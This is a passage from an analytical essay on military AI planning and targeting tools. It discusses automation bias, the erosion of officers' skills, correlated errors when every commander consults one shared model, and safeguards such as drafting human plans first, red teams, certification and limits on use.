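An officer learns to criticise plans partly by writing them. If software drafts every course of action, a captain may reach a senior staff post without having worked out how long a brigade takes to cross a river. She will still have to approve the software's estimate but will have little basis for doubting it. Wilcox and Metcalf expect critical and creative thinking to erode as users come to depend on AI. This is plausible, but their wargames were too short to measure it. To find out, researchers would have to follow officers for several years and test them regularly without the software.

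Staff cuts could have a faster effect. The 20 soldiers who used Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000, which is an obvious argument for smaller headquarters. RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that too many people still do military tasks that technology could do better and faster. Many of those jobs probably can go. But checking each day's target records in the Iran campaign would take about 21 analysts, more than the whole Maven cell. If a force counts only the people it needs to produce targets, it will cut those who could have checked them.

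Cuts to planning staff are hard to reverse because training replacements would take years, even though a headquarters can reinstall old software in a day. Once the planners had left, the headquarters might have no way to tell whether the machine's plans were getting worse, because nobody would be writing human plans for comparison.

Deference could spread to governments too. Echevarria recalls that in 2003 the US Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that stabilising Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Senior civilian officials dismissed this as "wildly off the mark". Echevarria thinks such advice would be harder to overrule if AI analysis supported it. Civilian leaders would keep the legal right to decide but might quietly defer to the military. Such deference could have been useful in 2003, but it would be dangerous if the analysis were wrong. Echevarria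 also expects politicians to buy rival analytics, which would at least give them a second opinion.

### One model advising every commander

The US Army tries to decentralise command through an approach called mission command, in which senior officers set the purpose of an operation and leave subordinates to decide how to carry it out. This is meant to use what junior leaders can see on the ground and generals can't. Captain Theo Lipsky, who teaches at West Point, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that AI could undermine this approach even if no general takes authority back. If every commander consults the same model, decisions become more centralised each time one of them defers to it.

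Suppose ten battalions each have a 10 per cent chance of adopting a badly flawed plan. If their errors are independent, one battalion will have a flawed plan on average, and the division can send its reserve to help. The chance of four or more flawed plans is only about 1.3 per cent. If all ten battalions follow one model, and a fault in it affects all their plans at once, the average is still one, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten plans are flawed, and the division can't rescue ten battalions.

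Lipsky also fears that leaders will trust the model over what they see themselves. For example, the model might recommend crossing at a ford that a lieutenant finds flooded. Under mission command, she should choose another route. But if her superiors can also see the recommendation, she may feel she has to justify departing from it, and may lose time asking for permission. Armies could reduce this pressure by treating such departures as normal, but they would have to establish this before the operation.

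Officers already share errors because they attend the same schools and learn the same doctrine. Lipsky accepts that human commanders make the same kinds of mistakes as machines, but he worries that soldiers will treat AI as more than human and so resist it less. A shared model can still give different advice to battalions in different situations. It might also strengthen junior leaders who have no staff, such as the squad leaders for whom the Army designed AGAMOTTO.

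The main reply is that software gives commanders more time for judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that easier prediction makes human judgement more valuable, and RUSI wants armed forces to rethink what people should contribute when working with machines. Small Wars Journal reports that officers in the staff-college wargaming experiment used language models to improve the depth and rigour of their analysis as well as its speed. If software takes over routine calculations, a commander could spend more time visiting subordinates or questioning the aim of the operation.

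Faster software gives nobody more time to think if a headquarters uses it mainly to process more targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in one day. Checking each of those for an hour would take 625 analysts, each working an eight-hour shift. A commander can protect time to think by setting aside time for review in the daily schedule and limiting the number of recommendations the staff handle.

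### Which safeguards are worth the time

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, states are still working out which methods work best. The times below are rough estimates for a headquarters that uses a planner daily.

| Safeguard | Cost in time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
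| Human plan first | 30 to 60 minutes per plan for an outline | Recommended, with indirect support |
| Independent red team | 2 to 8 hours per plan | Indirect support only |
| Displayed uncertainty | Seconds to read, longer to act on | Some, from the cadet experiment |
| Deliberate errors in training | About a day per exercise | Recommended, with indirect support |
| Planning without the system | Several days a year | Only recommended |
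| Unit certification | Several days, repeated after major updates | Only recommended |
| Incident reporting | Up to an hour per report | Only recommended |
| Limits on use | Little to apply, but the time the system would have saved is lost | Only recommended |

Staff who write their own plan before seeing the system's recommendation avoid being anchored by it, and can look for errors where the two disagree. Suppose the staff choose correctly between two routes 70 per cent of the time, the system does so 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and those cases will include seven of the system's ten errors. By examining about a third of the recommendations, the staff could therefore catch most of the system's mistakes. If they look at the system's answer first and copy it, they will have no disagreements to examine.

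Both Wilcox and Metcalf and Lipsky recommend a version of this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. The aircraft experiments can't show how much answering first helps, because no group saw the advice first. Answering first may also make people cling to their own plan, so the staff should settle disagreements with evidence, such as a drone flight over the disputed route. Telling people to hold off using the software isn't enough, since Donovan's users turned to it as soon as the organisers let them.

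A red team is a group of officers whose job is to defeat the plan. It can find failures that a staff under pressure would prefer not to see and ask whether the system's list of options leaves out a better one. The Go experiments support this approach, since trained attackers found weaknesses that ordinary play had missed, but they don't show that three officers with two hours could do the same to a military plan. The team also needs its own access to the original reports, or it will repeat any errors in the staff's shared account of the situation. A full red-team review is too slow for routine decisions and makes most sense for plans that commit a large part of the force.

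Officers can use displayed uncertainty to decide when to check an adviser's recommendations more carefully. The cadets were more willing to follow an adviser described as well tested, which suggests that trained users will respond to such information. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment doesn't show that displaying uncertainty improves decisions. A confidence figure can also be misleading if it comes from the same faulty simulator as the plan. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Showing a range of outcomes and the assumption most likely to be wrong would probably help more than showing a single percentage.

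Exercises with deliberate errors let officers experience a system failure before one matters. Lipsky compares this to the US Infantry School between the world wars, where George Marshall and Joseph Stilwell gave students bad maps. He wants the Army to give leaders faulty models and grade them on whether they notice. People make fewer automation-bias errors when a system's accuracy varies, which supports the idea, although this finding doesn't come from trials with commanders. The exercises could also make officers too distrustful, since Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people trust a system less after seeing it fail, even if it is usually very reliable. Instructors should therefore mix the errors with many cases in which following the system is right, and mark rejecting good advice as a mistake too.

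Regular planning without the system preserves the skills officers need to check it and prepares them to work without it if it fails. Lipsky compares this practice to teaching mortar crews to use a plotting board as well as a ballistic computer, and wants officers to requalify throughout their careers. The exercises would also produce human plans to compare with the machine's, which could reveal a decline in either. How often officers need this practice is unknown.

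CSET recommends training for all operators, formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of whole units. Certification tests how well people and software work together, which Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest can't be inferred from testing each alone. Frequent updates would make it hard to keep certification current. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires the adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release, and that eight vendors may now supply its most secret networks. If each vendor released a model every three months, there would be 32 a year. A unit that needed three days to certify on each model would spend 96 days a year doing so, and would have to skip most of the updates or certify on models it no longer used.

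CSET also wants each unit to have a responsible-AI officer who records software flaws and user mistakes, as the services already do for accidents. Serious errors may be rare in any one unit, but units that pool their reports can recognise a pattern much sooner. If a fault appears once every 50 days in each headquarters, 50 headquarters will together see it about once a day. But people can report only the errors they notice, and over-reliance makes errors harder to notice. Some may also stay silent if they expect punishment, so near misses need to be safe to report.

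Limits on use keep a system away from decisions where it hasn't been shown to work. CSET recommends that commanders authorise software for particular times, places and conditions, and change its settings as the risk changes. Lipsky would go further and confine AI mostly to simple, repetitive tasks, with only a small role in tactical planning and campaign design. This would prevent many errors, but commanders would also lose any good advice an AI planner could offer on harder problems. A narrower limit could exclude only conditions the planner hasn't been tested in, such as heavy jamming. It would need to be set in advance, because a commander short of time will be tempted to make an exception.

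A headquarters that has to decide faster can use fewer of these safeguards. A division that would otherwise spend eight hours war-gaming could spend one hour writing an outline, give a red team two hours, check the main assumption in another hour, and still save four. An air-defence crew with a minute to act can't do any of that. Its safeguards have to be training, certification and limits on the automatic settings, which must be in place before the aircraft appears.
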